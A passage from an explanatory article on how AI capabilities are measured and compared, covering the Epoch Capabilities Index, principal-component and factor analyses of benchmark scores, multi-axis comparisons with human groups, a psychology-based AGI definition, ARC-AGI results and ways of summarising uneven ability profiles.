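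The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty, for example, would leave all the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fix both by giving WinoGrande, a set of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−1.60)), or about 83 per cent. GPT-5, at 2.65, should get about 93 per cent, so WinoGrande barely separates them. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 would score 3 per cent and GPT-5 65 per cent.

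The published index uses different units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds a range of uncertainty to each estimate using Bayesian statistics. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the approach to four axes and includes human test-takers.

The evidence for a single dimension is how well the predictions fit, not the existence of the index, because the search would find a capability for every model even if abilities were completely unrelated. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions account for 81 per cent of the variation on average. Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by Anthropic, scores higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scores lower.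 On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models score higher than predicted and several Claude models score lower.

Ho and colleagues assumed that one number could describe a model because they wanted to try the simplest version first, but they acknowledge that it can't do so fully. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field. It also calculates separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For example, a model with a general index of 155 might do as well at mathematics as expected of a model at 160, and worse at other things.

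The index also has the weighting problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel raised about any single scale. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty makes its questions count about twice as much, even though no questions have been added. Ho and colleagues point this out, and add that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

### Principal components and "Claudiness"

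Principal component analysis finds patterns in a table of scores without assuming in advance that there is only one. It gives each benchmark a weight, then adds up each model's weighted scores. The first component is the set of weights, limited in overall size, that spreads the models' totals out as far as possible. The second component captures as much of the remaining differences as possible and must be uncorrelated with the first. Statisticians measure spread by variance and report the share of the total variance that each component accounts for.

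That share depends on the number of benchmarks as well as on how closely they agree. If every pair among *n* benchmarks has the same positive correlation *r*, the first component accounts for

(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*

of the variance in standardized scores. With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 75 per cent for two benchmarks, 60 per cent for five and 51 per cent for forty. A study with few benchmarks will therefore tend to report a more dominant first component than a study with many, even if abilities are equally correlated in both.

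In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham applied the method to the data behind the index. He kept only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. He estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, giving the closest ones the most weight. These estimates may make the data look more one-dimensional than they are, because they assume that models with similar scores on some benchmarks would have similar scores on the rest.

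The first component accounts for about half the variance. The weights Burnham lists for it are all positive and vary little, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics). To check which components could be due to chance, he compared them with the components of a same-sized table of random numbers. The first was far larger than anything in the random data, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. The second component gives most of its weight to seven benchmarks.

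| Benchmark | Kind of task | Weight in second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer through its screen | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer through its screen | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Understanding simple physics in pictures | −0.28 |
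| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

The five models that score highest on this component are all versions of Claude, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI. Burnham first thought that skill at long computer tasks raises a model's score, while skill at vision and perhaps mathematics lowers it. After a colleague looked at the component and said, "it's Claude", Burnham named it "Claudiness".

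When all the weights in the first component are positive, any second component must have both positive and negative weights, so the mixed signs don't by themselves show a trade-off between office work and mathematics. The grouping of the models is better evidence, because the calculation didn't use information about which company made each model. Anthropic has concentrated on programming and long computer tasks, which also fits the grouping.

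### Models released years apart

Epoch AI has also compared benchmarks in pairs, using rank correlations, which measure how similarly two tests order the models. The median correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and programming. So a model's rank on one benchmark typically predicts its rank on a benchmark in another category nearly as well as its rank on another benchmark in the same category.

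Correlations this high would make dominance fairly common. Suppose ten abilities follow the bell-curve model used earlier to compare two systems, with a correlation of 0.7 between each pair of abilities. One system then has about a 1 in 6 chance of beating another at all ten, up from 1 in 11 with the earlier correlation of 0.5.

Epoch cautions, however, that the correlations depend heavily on which models were tested. Newer models are better at almost everything, so a sample that covers many years will show strong correlations even if abilities have little else in common. For example, four models from 2023 might score either 10 or 30 in mathematics and either 10 or 30 in programming, with one model for each combination. Four models from 2025 might follow the same pattern with scores of 70 and 90. The two abilities would be uncorrelated within either year, but across all eight models the correlation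 would be 0.9 and the first component would account for 95 per cent of the variance.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tries to remove this effect from real data. It collects scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores are missing, because the newest benchmarks didn't exist when the early models came out and developers rarely run new models on old tests. The main analysis therefore uses the 19 models that have scores on the same five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in these scores.

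Krakauer then drew a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date explained between 47 and 72 per cent of the variation, depending on the benchmark. After he removed its effect, every pair of benchmarks still had a positive correlation, with an average of 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77 per cent of the remaining variation. A model that was unusually good at mathematics for its release date was usually good at programming for its date too. General progress over time therefore explains only part of the common dimension in these data.

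Such a model may have been larger than its contemporaries. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 groups of difficult language and reasoning tasks. The average rank correlation between groups was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 when he removed the part of each score predicted by the model's size, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). He argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies largely reflected model size.

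Neither adjustment shows that the original correlation was a mistake, because larger and newer models may really be better at everything. The unadjusted figures help predict whether next year's best model will be better than this year's at everything. The adjusted figures are more useful for choosing among models of similar size released in the same month, where readers should expect more exceptions to any overall ranking.

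Krakauer also claims that the common dimension has weakened. The first component accounts for 92 per cent of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77 per cent among seven models from April to September 2024. He attributes the fall to developers specializing, and says it can't result from progress over time because each period is short. But the first period lasted thirteen months and the second six, so shared progress could have raised the earlier figure more. Some of the benchmarks were also close to their maximum scores by 2024, which leaves less real difference between models to measure. With seven models in each group, the claim is at best a plausible guess. The share falls further, to 64 per cent, after September 2024, but Krakauer accepts that this figure can't confirm a second dimension, as it comes from only four models and a shorter list of four benchmarks.

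Another of Krakauer's arguments for specialization has a mathematical problem. When he subtracts the first component from the scores of all 19 models, most of the correlations among the remainders are negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that, apart from the general trend, gains in one ability come at the expense of another. But subtracting the first component forces each model's weighted remainders to add up to zero, so a model with a positive remainder on one benchmark must have a negative one elsewhere. For five benchmarks with equal weights and equally variable remainders, the average correlation must be exactly −0.25. Krakauer's weights are nearly equal, so his result is about what the subtraction would produce without any trade-off.

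The positive correlations are more informative than the negative ones. The remainders for competition mathematics and graduate-level science correlate at 0.59, and those for school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. The subtraction doesn't determine which benchmarks pair up this way, so these pairs may reflect real, if minor, groups of abilities.

### Why studies find different numbers of factors

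Psychologists more often use factor analysis, which fits models like Spearman's to the scores. Ryan Burnell and colleagues were the first to apply it to language models, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). According to Kearns, they found three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension, though the statistical fit was below the usual standard. David Ilić reported a single general factor the same year. In a larger study with Gilles Gignac (2024), he found a dominant factor and a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

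Two analyses from 2026 also found one dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used ten common benchmarks, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* used only cybersecurity tasks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 tasks | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | One dominant factor with 66% of the variance, and a smaller one |
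| Burnham | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | One component with about half the variance, and a borderline second |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | One component with 90%, or 77% without the time trend |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | One factor with 75% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 cybersecurity tasks | One component with 95% |

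These results conflict less than they seem to. In Burnell and colleagues' study, the comprehension factor correlates with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51, and the tasks correlate with one another at 0.56 on average. A general factor above the three narrower ones could describe the same data, and psychologists have long described human abilities with such a hierarchy. The percentages also aren't directly comparable, because the studies use different methods and different numbers of tests.

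The ADeLe Team, which developed a rival way to evaluate AI, attributes most of the disagreement to changing models and narrow tests. Like *g* in humans, the factors found in AI models reflect only differences within the group studied, so an ability that no model has this year may appear as a factor next year, once some models have learned it. The human population changes much more slowly. *BenchScope* (2026) therefore treats the number of dimensions as a property of a benchmark combined with a particular set of models, so researchers need to measure it again as models change.

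The choice of tests matters just as much. Ten mathematics tests would produce a strong common factor, but that factor would be skill at mathematics. The ADeLe researchers say that Burnham used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its own result partly as evidence that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The 95 per cent figure for cybersecurity shows how strong a common dimension can look when all the tests come from one field.

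Language models could have only one to three underlying capabilities and still have jagged profiles, although the ADeLe researchers say it is inconsistent to believe both. If every model were much better than people at recalling facts and much worse at long-term planning, and each new model improved a little at both, the models would differ from one another along a single dimension, yet every one of them would have a jagged profile. Studies of how models differ from each other can't show how any of them compares with a person.

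Their own method uses 18 abilities chosen in advance, including attention, reasoning and knowledge of various sciences. For each ability, a written scale rates how much of it a question requires. The researchers compare a model's results on easy and demanding questions to build a profile of its abilities, then use the profile to predict which new questions it will answer correctly. They tested these predictions on kinds of task they had held back. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method gave the first a higher chance of being answered correctly 73 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The profiles are therefore useful for predicting individual successes and failures, but this doesn't show that the 18 abilities are independent, because they could still rise and fall together from model to model.

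### One ability, or many that developers pay for separately

Burnham describes two possible reasons why one component accounts for so much of the variation in scores. In his "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves everything. In his "contingent" world, abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together there because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all the abilities.

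AI has looked in some periods like a set of separate abilities and in others like one general ability. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialized programs at one language task after another.

A simple model shows why benchmark scores alone can't tell us whether we are in the deep world or the contingent one. Suppose that spending one unit of effort on an ability raises it by one point and raises every other ability by *t* points, where *t* is 1 in the deep world and 0 in the contingent world. If every developer divides its effort evenly among ten abilities, the models differ only in the total effort behind them, so one component accounts for all the variance in their scores, whatever the value of *t*. But raising all ten abilities by one point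 takes 10 units of effort if *t* is 0, about 1.8 if *t* is 0.5, and 1 if *t* is 1.

Burnham regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic worked hard on programming and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. In the simple model, a developer that works more on programming than on mathematics will produce models with an uneven profile whenever *t* is less than 1. So Claudiness counts against the pure deep world, but it fits a *t* of 0.5 as well as a *t* of 0. Anthropic's work on programming may have improved Claude's mathematics considerably, while rivals that worked on mathematics directly improved their models' mathematics more.

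Burnham thinks developers' spending is stronger evidence. They spend heavily on practice environments for particular industries, where a model learns by reinforcement, which rewards its successful attempts. If practice in one field improved all the others equally, developers would have less reason to buy so many. But he says they might be buying these environments even if the training transfers well. Direct practice would still be the quickest way to please customers in a given industry whenever transfer is incomplete (*t* below 1).

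A test by Ho and colleagues, however, suggests that improving one ability also improves others, though they designed it to detect developers gaming the benchmarks. They divided recent benchmarks by whether any major developer had reported a result on them. If each ability took separate work and developers cared mostly about the results they advertise, their models should do much better on the benchmarks with reported results. The models' estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on those benchmarks, which is less than three months of progress at the rate the team measured for leading models, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But both groups include programming and puzzles, so this may only show that skill transfers between similar tests.

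Burnham suggests testing whether scores still follow the general component, as they should in the deep world, on a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has seen in training. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what would be unusual for a model. He also suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention, which would bias the choice of tests.

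Researchers could measure *t* more directly by training copies of one model by reinforcement, each in a different field with the same amount of computing power, and then testing every copy in every field. If each copy improved only in the field it was trained in, the contingent picture would be right for that kind of training, and if it improved equally in all fields, the deep picture would be right. The result would probably fall between the two, with more transfer from mathematics to physics than to running a meeting. It could also differ for the earlier stage of training on text, where a larger model learns more about everything in the text at once.

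Burnham expects broad improvement to continue even in a contingent world, as long as investors keep paying for it. But only the abilities that developers chose to train would improve.

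## How do AI abilities compare with human ones, domain by domain?

Most people do well on ARC-AGI, a series of tests François Chollet began to measure efficient learning, which he equates with intelligence. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Crowd workers averaged 77 per cent on the first version. But on the graduate science questions of GPQA Diamond, people who had or were studying for a PhD in another field scored 22 per cent, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Many AI models have shown the opposite pattern, doing well in science and poorly on the puzzles.

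A single-number index can't fit both patterns. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses an S-shaped curve on which test-takers score above 50 per cent exactly when their capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. If someone passes the puzzles and fails the science, their capability must lie between the two difficulties, so science must be the harder test. For a model that passes the science and fails the puzzles, the puzzles must be harder. But if the puzzles are harder than the science for every model, the index can still place all the models on one scale, even though people don't fit on it.

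*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, ran into this problem when it tried to put people on Epoch's scale. It treated groups of people as if they were AI models and estimated each group's capability from published scores. With all 38 benchmarks included, the average human came out above the domain experts, who have or are studying for PhDs in the subject of the test.

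Patchy data caused part of this. Most of the scores for average humans came from common-sense tests that AI models had done badly on, so the method rated people highly for passing them. When the researchers filled some of the gaps with plausible guesses, most expert groups moved back above the average human. For their main results, they left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, which restored the expected order and put domain experts level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That ranking covers only technical and scientific questions, because the eight excluded benchmarks tested much of what people do better than AI.

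### Four abilities instead of one

In September 2026 the lab published a new model that keeps the benchmarks people find easy and gives every test-taker four abilities, *θ*₁ to *θ*₄. Each benchmark has a difficulty *d*, a guessing floor *f* and four positive loadings, *a*₁ to *a*₄, which set how much each ability counts. The predicted score is

score = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *S*(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ + *a*₃*θ*₃ + *a*₄*θ*₄ − *d*)

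where *S* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. On an exam with four options per question, the floor is 0.25.

Suppose a science exam of this kind has a difficulty of 0 and depends almost entirely on the second ability, with a loading of 2. A person at −1 on that ability should score 34 per cent, and a model at +1 should score 91 per cent. A puzzle test can depend on the first ability in the same way, and on that ability the person may be at +1 and the model at −1. One set of numbers then fits both test-takers.

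Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

The calculation includes nine groups of people alongside the AI models: average humans, skilled generalists (highly educated people outside their own field), domain experts, a committee of each of these three, top performers, and two groups of high-school students. The table of scores is 94 per cent empty, and the average test-taker has only about six scores. Many combinations of abilities and loadings fit such sparse data about equally well, so the researchers added two assumptions.

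The first assumption strictly requires a domain expert to be at least as good as a skilled generalist at all four abilities, a committee to be at least as good as one of its members, and so on. Because the calculation assumes that some groups of people match or exceed others on every ability, its results can't be evidence for that. The second assumption is looser. Each release in a family such as Claude Opus is expected to improve on the one before, and by more if the gap between them is longer, but the scores can override this. Repeated runs of the calculation ended in two different sets of axes without these assumptions, while all ten runs with both assumptions found the same four axes.

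The researchers then compared models by how much probability each gave to scores it had not used. They summed the logarithms of these probabilities, so a higher total means better predictions. The four-axis model beat a one-axis model by about 1,000, with a standard error of 33. It also beat a three-axis model by about 191 and the same model without the assumptions by about 107. A single number evidently loses a lot of information once the data include people and the tests they find easy.

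The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it and on little else.

| Ability | Tests that define it | Best AI models compared with people, August 2026 | Projected crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Above average humans, about level with skilled generalists | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, questions on hazardous chemistry and biology | Above all nine groups | Already past |
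| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks such as software engineering | Just reaching skilled generalists | Committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as BoolQ and OpenBookQA | Below people, but only models from mid-2024 or earlier took the defining tests | None |

AI's lead in science is less impressive than it looks, because the tests reward recall across a whole field and no chemist remembers all of chemistry. On the hazardous chemistry questions, PhDs in the field scored 43 per cent and the best AI system scored 81 per cent. According to the model, AI systems have been ahead of people on this axis since 2023, even though nobody would have trusted one to run a laboratory then.

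The projected dates assume that progress will continue at the rate of the last year and a half. Their 95 per cent ranges extend for several more years, and for far longer on the agentic axis. Some of the human scores rest on very little data. The score for skilled generalists on hard competition mathematics comes from a single computer science PhD student who, according to the notes, doesn't especially like mathematics.

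Four of the ten runs fit the scores as well as the other six but place the human groups differently. On the agentic axis, they put people much lower, so the best AI models are about to pass every human group. On fluid intelligence, they put people somewhat higher, and the best AI models are still below the average human. So the runs don't settle whether AI has overtaken an ordinary person at abstract puzzles. The researchers think better human scores would help most, especially on long tasks, where they have only a handful.

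### Ten domains from the psychology of human intelligence

The lab derived its four axes from the scores, whereas *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of abilities from psychology. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, it uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which summarizes more than a century of factor analysis of human test scores. The theory places general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities below those.

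"A Definition of AGI" gives 10 points to each of ten broad abilities and counts a system with all 100 points as an AGI. A grader tests the system on tasks adapted from the ones psychologists give people, such as putting nonsense words in alphabetical order, finding the way out of a maze, or recalling a story from the day before.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
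| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Tasks involving images or sound, which the tested version of GPT-4 couldn't handle, accounted for 12 of those points, and reasoning and mathematics together accounted for 13. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories and 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements.

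Hendrycks and colleagues think that developers hide such gaps by relying on a system's strengths. For example, a programmer can paste an entire codebase into a model's context window, the text it can take in at once. The model then appears familiar with the project, but it has to read everything again next time. They call this a "capability contortion" and expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

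The scheme can't show how far a system exceeds people in any domain. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a model that proved major theorems would also score 10. The table therefore shows how uneven AI abilities are only up to the human level.

Totals below 100 depend on how the domains are weighted, whereas a system reaches 100 only by meeting the standard in every domain, whatever the weights. If long-term memory storage counted for half the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to about 32. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They warn that a system with 90 points but none for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

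These scores describe models from 2025 and earlier, so 57 is not an estimate of what the best current systems would get. Anyone can use the scheme's list of tasks to grade a newer model, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Should a machine take human tests?

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out a clear advantage of using an established theory. Psychologists settled the list of abilities before the dispute about AGI began, so a developer can't pass by choosing the abilities its own system has. But Hendrycks and his co-authors chose the tests and the weights themselves, and they don't specify whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted.

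Others object to the human standard itself. *A Bad Definition of AGI* argues that the definition relies on human-centred theories of mind to draw "gerrymandered borders" around intelligence. In a *Nature* commentary reported by Daily Nous in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist reach nearly the opposite verdict to Hendrycks. They think today's systems already count as generally intelligent once we compare them fairly and stop favouring human ways of thinking.

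Part of this disagreement is about what the word "AGI" is for. An employer who wants to know whether software can take over any desk job can reasonably start from what desk workers can do, and by that standard a system that forgets every conversation has a real defect. The same defect counts for much less in judging whether a system is intelligent at all, since people with severe amnesia can still reason.

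A more practical objection is that a test may measure something different in a machine than in a human. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) note in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that psychologists design these tests for adult humans. The tests are short and often published, so a language model may have seen them, or close variants, in training. In one classic test, the test-taker must say what a character believes about a box whose contents changed while she was away. A child who answers correctly has probably thought about the character's mind, but a model may have matched the story to hundreds of similar ones, and could fail when the story is unfamiliar.

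*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes using a score to describe what a system did on a test from using it to predict what the system will do elsewhere, which people often conflate. Even if the description is accurate, the prediction requires separate evidence from new tasks. The paper reports that when researchers ranked language models by their answers to human psychological questionnaires, the ranking didn't match how the models behaved on related tasks. For sexism and racism, models that ranked higher on the questionnaires tended to rank lower on the tasks. Tests of ability may transfer better than these questionnaires, which measure attitudes, but that would need to be checked.

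Human tests may also leave out abilities that machines lack. Like *g*, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll categories come from differences between people, so they probably miss abilities that nearly all adults share. One example is object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. Babies acquire it, so psychologists have no reason to test job applicants for it, and it isn't one of the ten domains.

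### Profiles for workplace tasks

Prunty and colleagues did include object permanence when they compared AI systems with the requirements of ordinary jobs. They used the ADeLe method, which rates how much of each ability a question requires. They made their own list of 18 abilities, each with a scale from 0 to 5, and two AI models used the scales to rate almost 20,000 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the raters didn't agree. They merged the other 16 into eight groups because many questions that required one ability also required others.

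They estimated each system's level on the eight abilities from which questions it got right and wrong. Their formula gives extra weight to the ability that falls furthest short of what the question requires. This is closer to a weakest-link rule than to the addition used in the lab's four-axis model. They chose the formula because it worked best on simulated test-takers with known abilities, but that doesn't show that real systems succeed and fail that way.

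The table gives the average level of six systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI, on a logarithmic scale.

| Ability | Average level |
|---|---|
| Semantic memory (knowledge of facts) | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 4.08 |
| Language | 4.02 |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory (memory of events) | 3.23 |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning (causes and the uses of objects) | 1.22 |
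| Object permanence | 0.29 |

All six systems had much the same relative strengths and weaknesses, but their overall scores differed. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.70 across the eight abilities and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.38, while the other four averaged between about 2.6 and 2.9.

The profiles' shared shape could partly reflect how the scales were set, however. Prunty and colleagues say that level 4 on one scale isn't necessarily equivalent to level 4 on another. If they had accidentally assigned low levels to hard object permanence questions, every system would look weak at object permanence, and all the profiles would dip there. People would look weak there too, but no people took the test, so we can't tell from the study how far any system is above or below the human level. The study also used mostly text, and the OpenAI systems were small, cheap ones such as GPT-4o mini.

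Comparisons between systems on the same ability don't have this problem. The six systems differed little in knowledge and language, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning, while Gemini 3 Flash came second with 2.37. This suggests that the better systems differ from the others more in planning and control than in knowledge.

The researchers also asked 410 employees which abilities mattered for their most important activities at work. Each employee divided 100 points among five abilities for each activity. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and knowledge of procedures got the most points for nearly everything, from checking to solving problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities in the study. Gemini 3 Flash had a slightly higher estimate for integration and control, but employees in very different jobs weighted the abilities similarly enough that the winner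 never changed. A single ranking would therefore have worked fairly well for choosing among these six systems at work.

### What has happened to the gap on ARC-AGI

Abstract puzzles used to be a standard example of tasks that were easy for people and hard for AI. According to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, GPT-5.1 scored 17.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of the grid puzzles. Its successor, GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, scored 54.2 per cent. The average human test-taker gets about 60 per cent, although a panel of people can together solve nearly all the puzzles. On the first version, GPT-5.2 Pro became the first model to exceed 90 per cent, well above the 77 per cent that crowd workers scored.

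The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as combining novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which real work also demands. People can solve all of the games, but when the test came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above about 0.5 per cent.

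*OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a post in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, covers the next few months. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 per cent, and in July GPT-5.6 scored about twenty times as much as GPT-5.5. The post presents it as remarkable that a model that could train another model by itself still failed more than nine out of ten games that ordinary people could beat. It adds that models would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued.

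Progress was at least that fast. Later in July, ARC Prize reported a score of 30 per cent in its post on Claude Opus 5. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it reported two scores from the same day for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes its moves back. ARC Prize got the lower score with its standard harness, which doesn't favour any developer. It got the higher one with a harness that has OpenAI's own features for managing context, the record of the game that the model works from. ARC Prize treats 62.7 as the figure to compare with other models, and it doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI.

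So more than a third of the available marks depended on software outside the model. Prunty and colleagues expect outside software to help with the weak abilities in their own study too. A background program that tracks objects, for example, would in effect give a system object permanence, so a profile of the model alone would underrate the product that a company installs. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call such help another contortion. The lower score is better for judging what the model has learned, and the higher one for judging which games the whole system can win.

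The four-axis projections were made just before Astra's release and define fluid intelligence by the earlier grid puzzles and VPCT, not by these games. If the games draw on the same ability, the models may match the domain experts well before spring 2027, the projected date. The games don't test whether a system remembers next week what it learned today, an ability on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero.

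## Can a profile be summed up as a volume?

One way to simplify a comparison of two systems on ten abilities is to treat each ability as an axis. Each system then fills a region of the resulting space, and a more able system fills a larger region. The mathematician Terence Tao used this picture in late 2025, in a Mastodon post about a popular drawing of human and AI abilities. He thought the drawing's two dimensions were better than one but still far too few. He described the space of cognitive tasks as extremely high-dimensional, and said that human performance in it is very spiky too.

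Tao uses "volume" as a figure of speech, not an established measure, and gives no formula for it. It has two natural readings. The first is the product of a system's levels on all the axes, just as the volume of a box is its length times its width times its height. The second is the share of all tasks that the system can do.

### Multiplying the levels

Suppose two more hypothetical systems are scored on three abilities, where 1 is the typical human level. System A is far above people on two and far below them on the third. System B is twice as good as people on all three.

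| | System A | System B | Typical person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 10, 10, 0.1 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Average | 6.7 | 2 | 1 |
| Product | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Weakest ability | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Best ability | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Product after splitting the third ability | 1 | 16 | 1 |

A has the higher average and the higher product, but B's weakest ability is better than A's. A's product is only 1.25 times B's, because A is five times as good as B on each of two abilities (a factor of 25) and B is twenty times as good as A on the third.

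Suppose the third ability is memory, and a psychologist splits it into memory for facts and memory for events. Each system has the same level on both halves as it had on the whole. Neither system has changed, but A's product falls to 1, the same as a typical person's, and B's rises to 16. If the psychologist had instead split one of A's strong abilities, A would have led by 100 to 16.

Squaring a scale has exactly the same effect as splitting it. If a memory test reported the square of the level, people would still score 1, A would score 0.01 and B would score 4, so the products would again be 1 and 16. Separately counting two abilities that always rise and fall together also has this effect, so a list with ten kinds of mathematics would in effect raise mathematical skill to the tenth power. Merging overlapping abilities, as Prunty and colleagues did, would change every system's volume too.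 The *ADELE technical blog* recommends fixing the list of abilities in advance, but this settles the number of axes only by choosing one.

Changing the units doesn't change how two profiles compare by product. If the unit for memory were a hundredth of the size, A would score 10 on it and B would score 200. The products would be 1,000 and 800, so A would still lead by a quarter. But comparisons by average or by weakest ability do depend on the units. B would now lead by average, 68 to 10, and A would lead by weakest ability, 10 to 2. Unlike the product, those two rules need a common unit, such as the human level, to mean anything.

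But the product needs a true zero on every axis. If the zero on the memory axis were set 0.05 too high, both systems' memory levels would fall by 0.05, and the products would become 5 and 7.8, which would put B ahead.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so ranking systems by volume is the same as ranking them by the plain average of their logarithms. A volume is therefore still a weighted total, in which an ability's weight is the number of axes assigned to it. Anyone who splits memory into two axes can cancel the extra weight by taking the square root of each score before multiplying, but this only works if they already know how much memory should count. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to weighted totals therefore applies to volumes too.

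### Fourati's coherence measure

Averages and products belong to one family of formulas, and Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses the whole family to penalize uneven profiles. For levels *s*₁ to *sₙ*, the generalized mean is

*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *sₙ*^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product and so ranks systems as the product does. With *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down much further, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. The lower *p* is, the harder it is for a strength to make up for a weakness.

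System B scores 2 at every value of *p*, because its levels are all 2. System A scores 6.7 at *p* = 1, about 2.2 at *p* = 0 and about 0.3 at *p* = −1. B scores higher than A when *p* is below about −0.03.

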